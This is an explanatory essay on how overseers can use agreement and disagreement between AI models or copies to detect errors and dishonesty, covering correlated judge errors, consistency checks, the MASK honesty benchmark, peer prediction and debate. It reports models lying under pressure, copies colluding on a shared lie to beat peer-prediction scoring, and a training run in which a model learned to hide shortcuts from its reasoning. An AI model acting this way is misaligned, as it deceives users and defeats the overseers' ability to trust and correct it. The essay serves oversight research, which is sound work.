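The formula for the effective number of voters in a debate applies to any panel of judges, and it comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The share of judges who are wrong then has variance

$$\frac{v}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For independent judges it would be v/n. The panel is therefore worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

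*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. Their errors on 1,000 RewardBench items had an average correlation of 0.44, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2 independent votes. Adding more judges at this correlation would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.44 ≈ 2.3 votes.

Kohli also asked the nine models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority of the models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation with equally accurate but independent judges, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason step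 by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

A panel's effective number of votes measures how much independent information it has, not how often its majority is right. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the five weak judges counted as 2.8 effective votes and their majority was right 70.5% of the time, while the three strong judges counted as 1.4 and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Adding the five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

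An average correlation between pairs can also understate how often every model is wrong on the same question, when no method of voting or choosing among them can succeed. Chen (2026) examined 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, every model was wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. This almost never happened with multiple-choice versions of the same science questions, perhaps because at least one model usually picks the right option by luck.

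The overlap can be even greater for numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. A high correlation doesn't prove that the models reasoned badly. Two ideal Bayesians who had pooled all their evidence would make identical forecasts, so their errors would be perfectly correlated and asking the second one would add no information.

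In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and answers from thirty different models would be worth about 1.65. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error on each question barely changed. An overseer shown only the final answers would see much more agreement but hardly any more accuracy.

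### Whether different model families help

Gorbett and colleagues found that checking a model with one from another family, rather than the same family, made their errors less alike but did little to reduce false agreement. With their simpler type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

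The benefit is so small partly because about half of the false agreement comes from the p₁p₂ term in the false-agreement formula, which depends only on the models' accuracy. Two of the five families also had just one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded those two models, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims with the simpler probe, while the chance overlap stayed at about 5%. A gain of one percentage point is small, given that false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs and datasets.

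Other measurements also suggest that a model's developer is a poor guide to its errors. In Kohli's sentence task, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from two developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most alike at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Pairs of one strong and one weak judge had a correlation of only 0.07, but a weak judge also makes many errors of its own. An overseer who can get some questions with known answers should therefore measure how often two models are wrong together, instead of relying on who developed them.

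### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Often the overseer has no known answers to check the models against. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution that uses pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". The overseer asks each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. The overseer can detect this without knowing which claim is true.

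Each pair contains one true claim and one false claim, so two models that both accept both claims have agreed on a false one. The share of pairs in which this happens is therefore a minimum for the false-agreement rate, and Gorbett and colleagues call it the consistency floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true claim. The overseer then knows that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, but the actual rate is 10%.

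The check can't reveal a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look exactly like agreement on the truth. If the truth of the two claims were reversed, the same answers would be correct, so no analysis of the answers alone can tell the two cases apart. (Models that coordinated a false report could pass the check in the same way.)

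The share of false agreements that the floor detects depends on how the models tend to answer. It detected 71% to 98% of those in the models' unadjusted outputs, partly because the models said yes too often. After the researchers corrected for this, it detected 30% to 78%, and for probes trained on both claims of each pair, it detected 5% to 77%. A model trained to be consistent would rarely contradict itself, so its floor would be close to zero however many errors it shared with others. A low floor is therefore no evidence that two models share few errors. The check also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or none.

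To find shared flips, the overseer has to review some of the claims on which the models agree, and confidence can help to choose which ones. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had accepted by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. Of the most doubtful 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. Their best results came from probes trained to recognize true statements, which worked better than a detector trained specifically on shared errors.

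### When agreement is still useful

Agreement between models can carry information even when the models aren't fully independent. In Kohli's sentence task, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. An overseer with limited time should check the disputed items first, but shouldn't treat the unanimous ones as certain.

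Agreement is worth more when there are many possible wrong answers. Two models that are both wrong about a yes/no question must give the same answer, but on a mathematics problem they may give different ones and so alert the overseer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, describes this with a number s, the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. For two models that each have error rate p, Liu's formula for the chance that they agree on that wrong answer simplifies to

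$$s^2\left[p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)\right]$$

When s is 1, as it is for yes/no questions, this is the false-agreement rate for two equally accurate models. If p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, the models then agree on a wrong answer 19.5% of the time. If s is 0.3 instead, they do so 1.8% of the time, even though they are both wrong on the same question just as often.

Liu tested this with four models from different developers, each of which answered every problem once. The four models never all agreed on a wrong answer in 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They did so on 3% of the GPQA science questions and on 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

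The panel was also better than repeated samples at choosing among one model's solutions. Qwen3-235B produced 12 solutions to each problem in a set of olympiad mathematics problems. A vote among those solutions picked the right answer for 65.4% of the problems, while the panel's most common answer was right for 72.6%. On GPQA, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Part of the panel's advantage might come from including more accurate models, but Liu reports that the advantage remained when the models were matched for accuracy.

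A second model can also reveal errors that the first model repeats in every sample, which comparing those samples would miss. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Gorbett and Jana had a second model process the first model's answer without writing one of its own. On three benchmarks covering general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, signals from the second model flagged errors better than the first model's uncertainty did. Some methods that had the models generate more text did better still, but they required ten to a hundred times as much computation.

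*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which presents a method for testing models on a particular application, treats disagreement as a reason to look more closely and agreement as only weak evidence of correctness. In one test, the researchers tried a second model to save money. It disagreed with the original model on a single item, which led them to a wrong translation that their system had accepted without warning. Such a disagreement gives an overseer a specific item to check, though it doesn't show which model is wrong, and both answers may be acceptable.

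## Can disagreement between instances reveal dishonesty?

When two instances disagree, one of them may be reporting something other than its actual estimate. The agreement theorems can't show this by themselves, because insincerity is only one of several ways their assumptions can fail. But in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) combined the theorems with some facts about people and concluded that most human disagreements are dishonest. Parts of their argument work better for copies of a model than for people, and one part works much worse.

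### Why human disagreements might be dishonest

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest if the two sides respect each other's relevant abilities and accept that each is stating a best estimate of the truth. They call it dishonest if it arises mainly because people systematically violate the standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others. People can be dishonest in this sense while believing everything they say, so this isn't the usual meaning of the word.

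The argument starts from the result that truth-seeking people with a common prior shouldn't knowingly disagree. They don't have to be rational in every respect. Cowen and Hanson compare a mind to a company with many irrational employees and a rational chief executive, who treats their reports as data and corrects for their biases before announcing anything. Two companies run this way shouldn't agree to disagree. Differences in mood or style of thinking don't excuse disagreement, because someone who doesn't know which state of mind is most reliable should want to average over many of them, including other people's.

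Yet people disagree constantly. Cowen and Hanson reject lying as the explanation, because most people have a strong impression that they believe what they say. Ignorance of the theory doesn't explain it either, since academics who know the theory still disagree, even with each other. The remaining explanation is that people have different priors. Genes could encode a general belief that one reasons better than others, though not an opinion on every topic people argue about. Chance influences, such as how a person first heard about a topic, then produce different opinions, and this self-favoring prior keeps people from giving them up.

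People seem to disapprove of self-favoring priors in others. In a survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field, and most of us would call that self-flattery. A self-favoring prior also violates what Cowen and Hanson call indexical independence. John's chance of being right may depend on his education or intelligence, but it shouldn't depend on whether the person estimating it is John. If people hold priors that they would criticize in anyone else, and self-deception keeps them from noticing, their disagreements are dishonest by Cowen and Hanson's definition.

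### Objections to the argument

Cowen and Hanson admit that a reader can escape their conclusion by accepting self-favoring priors as rational and no longer criticizing other people for them. In a related objection, a commenter on a 2015 post at Econlib, an economics website, suggested that most debaters may have different priors rather than being dishonest. Cowen and Hanson agree that the priors differ, but they need to show that people reject such priors, and their evidence for that is indirect. We may laugh at the sociologists because half of them can't fit into the top ten, without having any view about which priors are rational.

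The Econlib post points out that the theorem gives you a reason to defer only if the other person is also an honest truth-seeker. Its example is Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*, who wonders whether he must be the mad one because his torturer is so much cleverer. Cowen and Hanson largely agree. They think a truth-seeker's main question is whether the other side is more likely to be self-deceived, but they offer no reliable way to find out.

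They also estimate how rare it is to be "meta-rational", which means being an honest truth-seeker who understands the theory and has no self-favoring prior. If a share f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C long conversations with random others, the expected number of pairs who would stop disagreeing dishonestly is

$$\frac{f^2CN}{2}$$

If one person in 10,000 were meta-rational, and two billion people had 100 conversations each, there should be 1,000 pairs of meta-rational people who have talked to each other. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from possible cases in cult-like relationships, and conclude that hardly anyone is meta-rational. But 1,000 pairs among two billion people would be very easy to overlook.

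Lederman's models add a more basic difficulty, because in them people with a common prior disagree openly without any self-favoring prior or insincerity.

### Which steps apply to models

Copies of a model can't blame a disagreement on different priors, which removes the excuse that gives Cowen and Hanson the most trouble.

Indexical independence also applies more clearly to copies. Two copies with the same context are equally reliable, so neither has a reason to prefer an answer just because it gave that answer. Some models may still prefer their own answers. In the debates about moral dilemmas, GPT-4.1 deferred readily to other models before it had given a verdict, but almost never afterwards. That looks like a bias in favor of its own answers, although a model with this bias isn't necessarily lying.

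Cowen and Hanson's reason for ruling out lying fails for models. They rely on people's impression of their own sincerity, but a model's assurance that it is sincere is another output, and the training that produced a false statement could have produced that assurance too.

Their definition of dishonesty is also awkward for models, because the standards a model professes may change with the prompt. It is more useful to call a model's report dishonest if it differs from another measure of the model's belief, such as its answer to a neutral question, its answers across repeated samples or a reading of its activations.

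Suppose a drug causes headaches and a model tells a patient that it doesn't. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Answer to a neutral question | Answer to the patient | Origin of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No headaches | No headaches | A misleading trial in the training data |
| Self-deception | No headaches | No headaches | Training that rewarded reassurance and changed the model's estimate |
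| Lying | Headaches | No headaches | A reason to reassure this patient |

In people, self-deception means holding a belief because it serves some goal other than truth, without realizing it. The closest equivalent in a model is an estimate that training shifted for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Only a lie is a dishonest report under the definition above. Error and self-deception produce the same answers, so telling them apart requires knowing something about how the developer trained the model.

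The definition is only as reliable as the second route. A model that lies to the patient might also lie in answer to the neutral question. Two routes can also give different results when the model has no reason to mislead anyone, as Qwen's first-token and stated probabilities did. Using a model's written reasoning as the second route doesn't remove the problem, because that reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports.

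### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this kind of comparison. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The researchers use a pressure prompt to give the model a reason to say something false. They also ask about the same claim neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the claim is yes/no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. If the model avoids the question under pressure, they record an evasion. They count a lie only when the model gives a definite answer under pressure that contradicts its neutral one.

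The truth of the claim plays no part in this count. A model that is consistently wrong is inaccurate but honest, and one that contradicts a mistaken belief is dishonest even if it happens to say something true. (In one of MASK's six kinds of prompt, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes, the operator's instructions supply the facts, so the researchers don't need to ask for the model's belief.)

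Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (correlation −0.60).

The measure is reasonably reliable but imperfect. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been true, and its replies matched the benchmark's results in 83.6% of cases. A bigger problem is that the test assumes an intent to mislead instead of measuring it. In some prompts, the user asks the model to write disinformation, and a model that complies helps deceive somebody else without deceiving that user.

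Every lie in MASK is also a disagreement between copies of a model, because the pressured and neutral answers come from the same weights and only the contexts differ. Ren and colleagues left out prompts with purported new evidence, since a model could reasonably revise its beliefs in response. In Aumann's terms, they tried to give the pressured copy an incentive to lie without giving it private information.

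### Shared falsehoods and differing incentives

Copies also share any tendency to lie, because that tendency is in the weights. Whether it makes them disagree depends on their contexts. Suppose two copies would both give the true answer to a neutral question, but that under their actual prompts they give a particular false answer with probabilities h₁ and h₂. If their draws are independent, they disagree with probability

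$$h_1(1-h_2)+h_2(1-h_1)$$

| Situation | First copy gives the false answer | Second copy gives the false answer | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an incentive to lie | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the first has an incentive | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Both have the same moderate incentive | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| Both have the same overwhelming incentive | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Dishonesty makes copies disagree repeatedly in the same direction only if their incentives differ. If both copies always lie, they agree as completely as two honest copies do. If each lies 60% of the time, they often disagree, but in no consistent direction.

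Training can also instil a falsehood that a model repeats without any incentive in the context. If training has convinced a model that a harmful drug is harmless, every copy will say so to patients, doctors and regulators. The copies will agree, and a neutral question won't expose the problem. An overseer would be more likely to notice it by asking a model with different training, though models also share innocent errors.

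*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests what happens when an instance's role gives it an incentive. In one case, a shop's records and written policy show that a customer is entitled to a refund to their card. The researchers first ask the model neutrally whether the customer is owed the refund, and they score the case only if the model answers correctly. The same model then acts as the shop's agent in a conversation with the customer. In one version, its instructions favor keeping the money but don't mention lying. In another, the instructions are to deny the refund and give a false explanation. An honest control version has no conflicting incentive.

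The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas of customer service. In 48 of them the company is right to refuse, and these cases test whether the model and the grader can recognize a justified denial. Among 18 models, some rarely made false claims when given only the business incentive, while others made them in several areas. Explicit instructions to lie substantially raised the rate of false claims for most models. The company's wish to keep the money is not evidence about what it owes, so private information can't explain why a model denies a refund it had just recognized as due.

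More recent models also respond to incentives. *DecepEval* (2026) compared nine leading models under neutral conditions and under conditions that encouraged deception. Encouragement increased deception in every model and every type of task, and some models that did well under neutral conditions did worse than their rivals when encouraged to deceive. An overseer who compares instances only under neutral conditions could therefore trust the wrong model.

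How much deception a test finds also depends on what it counts as deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gave seven models software tasks without added pressure. GPT-5.5's deception rate was 2.5% on the tasks for what the benchmark calls active deception and 44.2% on those for passive deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested models under pressure, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found the highest rate in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper suggests that models with high rates may be quicker to report an unfinished action as a success. Such a report could be a lie or careless reporting, and unlike the refund test, *AgentDecept* doesn't seem to check first what the model knows.

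### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

If an operator assigns two copies opposite sides of a debate, and everyone involved knows it, neither copy is reporting its own estimate, so their disagreement is not evidence about whether the model is honest.

Debate may still help an overseer if false positions are harder to defend. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier experiments had tested this only with factually wrong positions, which a debater might sincerely believe. They instead used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and measured the debaters' beliefs beforehand. They asked OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which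 any model's answer changed, which left 145.

The models then chose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's belief, the model often switched to the judge's side, but it rarely switched without that description. Two copies that expect different judges may therefore take opposite sides, even though they give the same answer to a neutral question. Choosing the side that is easier to defend in a debate isn't lying, but the same sensitivity to the audience would be a problem if a model had been asked for its honest opinion.

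A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner of each debate. All four debaters had higher Elo ratings, a measure of success based on wins and losses, when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' beliefs, it rated the arguments that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

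The judge's own opinions could explain both results. It favored the same side of a given question in about 85% of its decisions, whoever was arguing, so those opinions probably mattered a great deal. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, as models with similar training might, the debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs even if their arguments were no better. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a judge can tell when a debater is insincere. Carro and colleagues also describe their method of measuring beliefs as relatively weak.

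### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction uses disagreement more directly. It is a way of rewarding people for honest answers when nobody can check those answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model, the source, gives an answer A_s, and another, the target, gives an answer A_t. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's. The source's score is

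$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The source scores well if its answer helps the expert predict the target's. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is correct.

For example, the two independent models from earlier, each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, give the same answer 58% of the time. An expert who knows this starts by giving each possible target answer a probability of 0.50, then raises it to 0.58 if the source has given that answer or lowers it to 0.42 if it hasn't. With natural logarithms, the source gains 0.148 for a match and loses 0.174 for a mismatch. An honest source averages about +0.013 per question. A source that always reverses its answer matches only 42% of the time and averages −0.039.

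But if the target also reverses its answers, the two match 58% of the time again, and both lying models get the same scores as honest ones. Peer prediction thus penalizes a model for lying differently from the others, but can miss a lie they all tell.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that if all the models share a prior, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to deviate. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee that a model never trained on these scores will be honest. Their second theorem doesn't assume a shared prior. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, their priors are all drawn from the same population, and those priors don't differ too much.

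Qiu and colleagues ran copies of a model that differed only in whether the prompt asked for honest or deceptive answers. Depending on the expert, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, where guessing would give 50%. Small experts often did well. With one of 360 million parameters, the honest copy of a model about eight times the expert's size outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. Larger experts were not always better, and with one of 7 billion parameters, the scores were negatively correlated with correctness.

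They also varied the number of deceptive copies in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored better when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. Copies of one model can collude without communicating, because they can respond to the same incentive with the same lie.

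Peer-prediction scores can also serve as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter model less accurate by training it on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

### When training changes what a model discloses

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it took a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well. The model learned to mention shortcuts less often, but not necessarily to take fewer.

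Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

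Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned 89. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned 80. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, but someone who counted only the admissions would see a slight improvement.

Comparing copies of the final model wouldn't have revealed this, because they would all have learned to mention shortcuts less. Google instead compared the run with a similar one in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The incident also shows a risk in using written reasoning as a second source of evidence about a model's beliefs, since training can alter the reasoning and the answer together.

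### How much a disagreement should change an overseer's mind

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will lie about some question when it has an incentive to. If the model is honest, random draws make two copies disagree 30% of the time. If it lies, two copies disagree 80% of the time when only one of them has the incentive, and 5% of the time when both do. By Bayes' rule, after asking each copy once, the overseer should give the following probabilities that the model lies:

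| Which copies have the incentive | After they disagree | After they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 23% | 3% |
| Both | 2% | 13% |

Disagreement is evidence of dishonesty only if the copies' incentives differ, and even then chance is the most likely explanation in this example. If both copies have the same incentive, agreement is slight evidence of dishonesty, because liars with the same motive agree more often than honest copies whose answers vary at random.

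The direction of the disagreement matters too. If the shop's agent says the customer is owed a refund and a neutral copy says otherwise, the shop's incentive to avoid refunds can't explain the disagreement. If the agent repeatedly denies refunds that neutral copies say are owed, dishonesty becomes much more plausible, as long as the agent's instructions contain no evidence about what the customer is owed.

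## How can an overseer tell the causes of a disagreement apart?

In the refund case, the overseer knows what the shop's records show and what the shop gains from a denial. Often an overseer has only two conflicting answers and must work back to the cause. Suppose a bank asks two instances how likely a bakery is to repay a loan. The first says 90% and the second says 60%. There are five likely causes:

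- sampling: random draws happened to produce a high number in one run and a low one in the other;
- different information: only the second instance has read about a lawsuit against the bakery;
- different training: the instances run on different models, which rate small businesses differently;
- limited reasoning: one of them added up the bakery's debts wrongly;
- dishonesty: the first works for a branch that earns a commission on every loan, and it reports a higher number than its own estimate.

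All five can produce the same two numbers, but the gap between the numbers responds differently when the overseer changes the conditions.

### Six tests, from cheapest to most demanding

The overseer should start by asking both instances the question many more times, with fresh random draws. Suppose each instance's estimate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Two copies with identical contexts would then differ by 30 points or more about one time in six. If the overseer averages 25 runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only about 4 points, so a 30-point gap between them can't plausibly be chance. Every later test depends on this step, because without it any change in the answers might come from the new random draws.

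If the gap remains, the overseer can swap the two models' contexts, so that each model gets everything the other has read. The cause is in the context if the higher estimate moves with the context, and in the weights if it stays with the model. If the models are two copies, the overseer learns nothing from swapping whole contexts, because each copy will behave as the other did. The overseer should instead swap one part at a time, such as the documents, the instructions or the order of the material.

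Next, the overseer puts all the documents into both contexts, in the same order, without changing either instance's instructions. If the second instance's low estimate came from the lawsuit, the first should now lower its own. Sharing the documents directly is safer than asking the instances to inform each other, which mostly failed in the maze experiments.

An overseer can test whether limited reasoning caused the disagreement by giving both instances more time to reason or a tool for running programs. For example, a mistake in adding up debts should disappear when an instance does the sum in code. But extra reasoning can push a model further toward the side it already favored, so a gap that stays the same or grows doesn't rule out bad reasoning. An independent calculation is a better test than more written reasoning.

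The fifth test is to have the instances exchange probabilities and check whether an onlooker can predict the next change, which shouldn't be possible if they are ideal Bayesians who share a prior. Suppose that in many similar conversations the second instance gives 60%, and the first sees this and still gives 90%. The second instance's next estimate should then average 90%. If it averages 65%, the second instance is moving only a sixth of the way, and at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Outcomes can help show which instance is at fault. If borrowers in these cases repay 90% of the time, the second instance gives the first too little weight, whereas a 65% repayment rate means the first instance's estimates are too high. The overseer should use averages over several draws here too, because an unusually high draw tends to be followed by a lower one, which looks like predictable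 movement.

Finally, the overseer can change which answer benefits the instance's branch. The bank might tell the first instance that its branch now earns a commission on refusals instead of loans. Neither commission is evidence about the bakery, so an honest estimate shouldn't move. Reversing the incentive is more informative than removing it, because the overseer can then check whether the answer changes direction. The overseer should also ask for a probability rather than a recommendation, because two branches may reasonably make different recommendations at the same probability if a bad loan costs one of them more.

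The following table shows the expected gap between the two instances' average answers for each cause. Sampling appears only in the first row because averaging removes its effect.

| Test | Sampling | Different information | Different training | Limited reasoning | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample and average | Closes | Stays | Stays | Often stays | Stays |
| Swap contexts | | Follows the documents | Stays with the model | Either | Follows the instructions |
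| Pool the documents | | Closes | Stays | May stay | Stays |
| Allow more reasoning | | Stays | Stays | Usually shrinks | Stays |
| Exchange probabilities | | Closes, in no predictable direction | Predictably stays | Often moves predictably | Moves predictably toward the rewarded answer |
| Change the incentive | | Stays | Stays | Stays | Moves with the incentive |

### Causes that look alike

An overseer can usually tell different information from dishonesty by swapping the documents and the instructions between instances separately. Swapping whole contexts can't distinguish the two causes, because in both cases the answer changes with the context.

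Sampling can hide limited reasoning. If a model finds the right method in only half of its runs, two copies will have the same average across runs, and their disagreement on a single run will be noise. The overseer may dismiss it for that reason, even though more computation would reduce it.

Disagreement caused by limited reasoning can also look like the result of different training. In one case, some models' scores for company transcripts differed because of miscounted words, but an overseer who had tried only resampling and pooling would have attributed the difference to the models' priors.

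The hardest causes to tell apart are different training and a falsehood that training has instilled. Such a falsehood doesn't depend on an incentive in the context, so it persists in every test. To tell the two apart, the overseer needs questions with known answers or information about how the developer trained the model.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule combines these predictions with how common each cause is. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose two instances of different models disagree, and the disagreement remains after the overseer has resampled the answers and pooled the evidence. If π is a cause's probability beforehand and s is the chance that a disagreement with that cause would survive both steps, then

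$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{survives}) = \frac{\pi\, s}{\sum \pi\, s}$$

where the sum covers all five causes.

| Cause | Probability before | Chance of surviving | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 11% |
| Different information | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 9% |
| Different training | 15% | 0.80 | 0.120 | 52% |
| Limited reasoning | 13% | 0.40 | 0.052 | 22% |
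| Dishonesty | 2% | 0.80 | 0.016 | 7% |

The products add up to 0.233, and dividing each by this total gives the last column, whose entries sum to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Dishonesty becomes more than three times as likely as it was at the start, but it is still the least likely explanation. Different training remains 7.5 times as likely as dishonesty, because the disagreement is equally likely to survive the tests under either cause. Running the same two tests more carefully would not change that ratio.

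If the instances are copies, different training is impossible. Removing that row and dividing by the new total of 0.113 gives 46% for limited reasoning, 22% for sampling, 18% for different information and 14% for dishonesty. Given the same observation, dishonesty is therefore about twice as probable between copies as between different models.

To separate dishonesty from different training, the overseer has to change the incentive, because repeating a test that leaves it unchanged won't tell the two apart. Suppose the disagreement disappears whenever the overseer removes the incentive and returns whenever the overseer restores it. If this pattern has a probability of 0.80 under dishonesty and 0.05 under every other cause, the probability of dishonesty rises from 7% to 54%.

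The calculation assumes that each disagreement has a single cause. Real disagreements may have several, such as a lawsuit that only one instance has read about and a commission that leads the other to exaggerate. Pooling the documents would then resolve part of the disagreement, and the overseer would have to test the rest separately.

### Asking the instances to find the crux

The instances themselves may be able to help find the cause. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which two advisers look for the crux of their disagreement, meaning the disputed premise or step behind it. The idea comes from Double Crux, a technique people use to resolve arguments.

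Both advisers first answer a multiple-choice question independently and list their reasoning in four or five steps. Each then reads the other's answer and steps, and does the following:

1. It lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
2. For each conflict, it says whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rewrites its reasoning.
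4. It states low, medium or high confidence.

The exchange stops when the advisers agree or after five turns. A weaker model, the judge, then reads their final answers and reasoning and gives its own verdict. It may reject an answer that both advisers support.

One question asks which of several numbers is an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, calculating 24 as 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one 7. A judge who couldn't have solved the puzzle can settle the disagreement by counting the numbers in that calculation.

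Jiang and colleagues took 620 questions on which two advisers naturally disagreed and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, from a broader graduate-level set called SuperGPQA, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 formed one pair of advisers, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking the other. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the comparison debates, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five rounds. With independent advice, the judge read five rounds of argument from each adviser, but neither adviser saw the other's. Average accuracy was:

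| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Looking for the crux | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two advisers was right on each question, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that on average. Looking for the crux beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, but accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have done slightly better overall.

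An overseer may not know which adviser is stronger, though. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a balanced selection of questions, where each adviser was right about half the time. The procedure averaged 58.8% accuracy over the 12 combinations, so the discussion does seem to help. But on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time, which is worse than either adviser alone.

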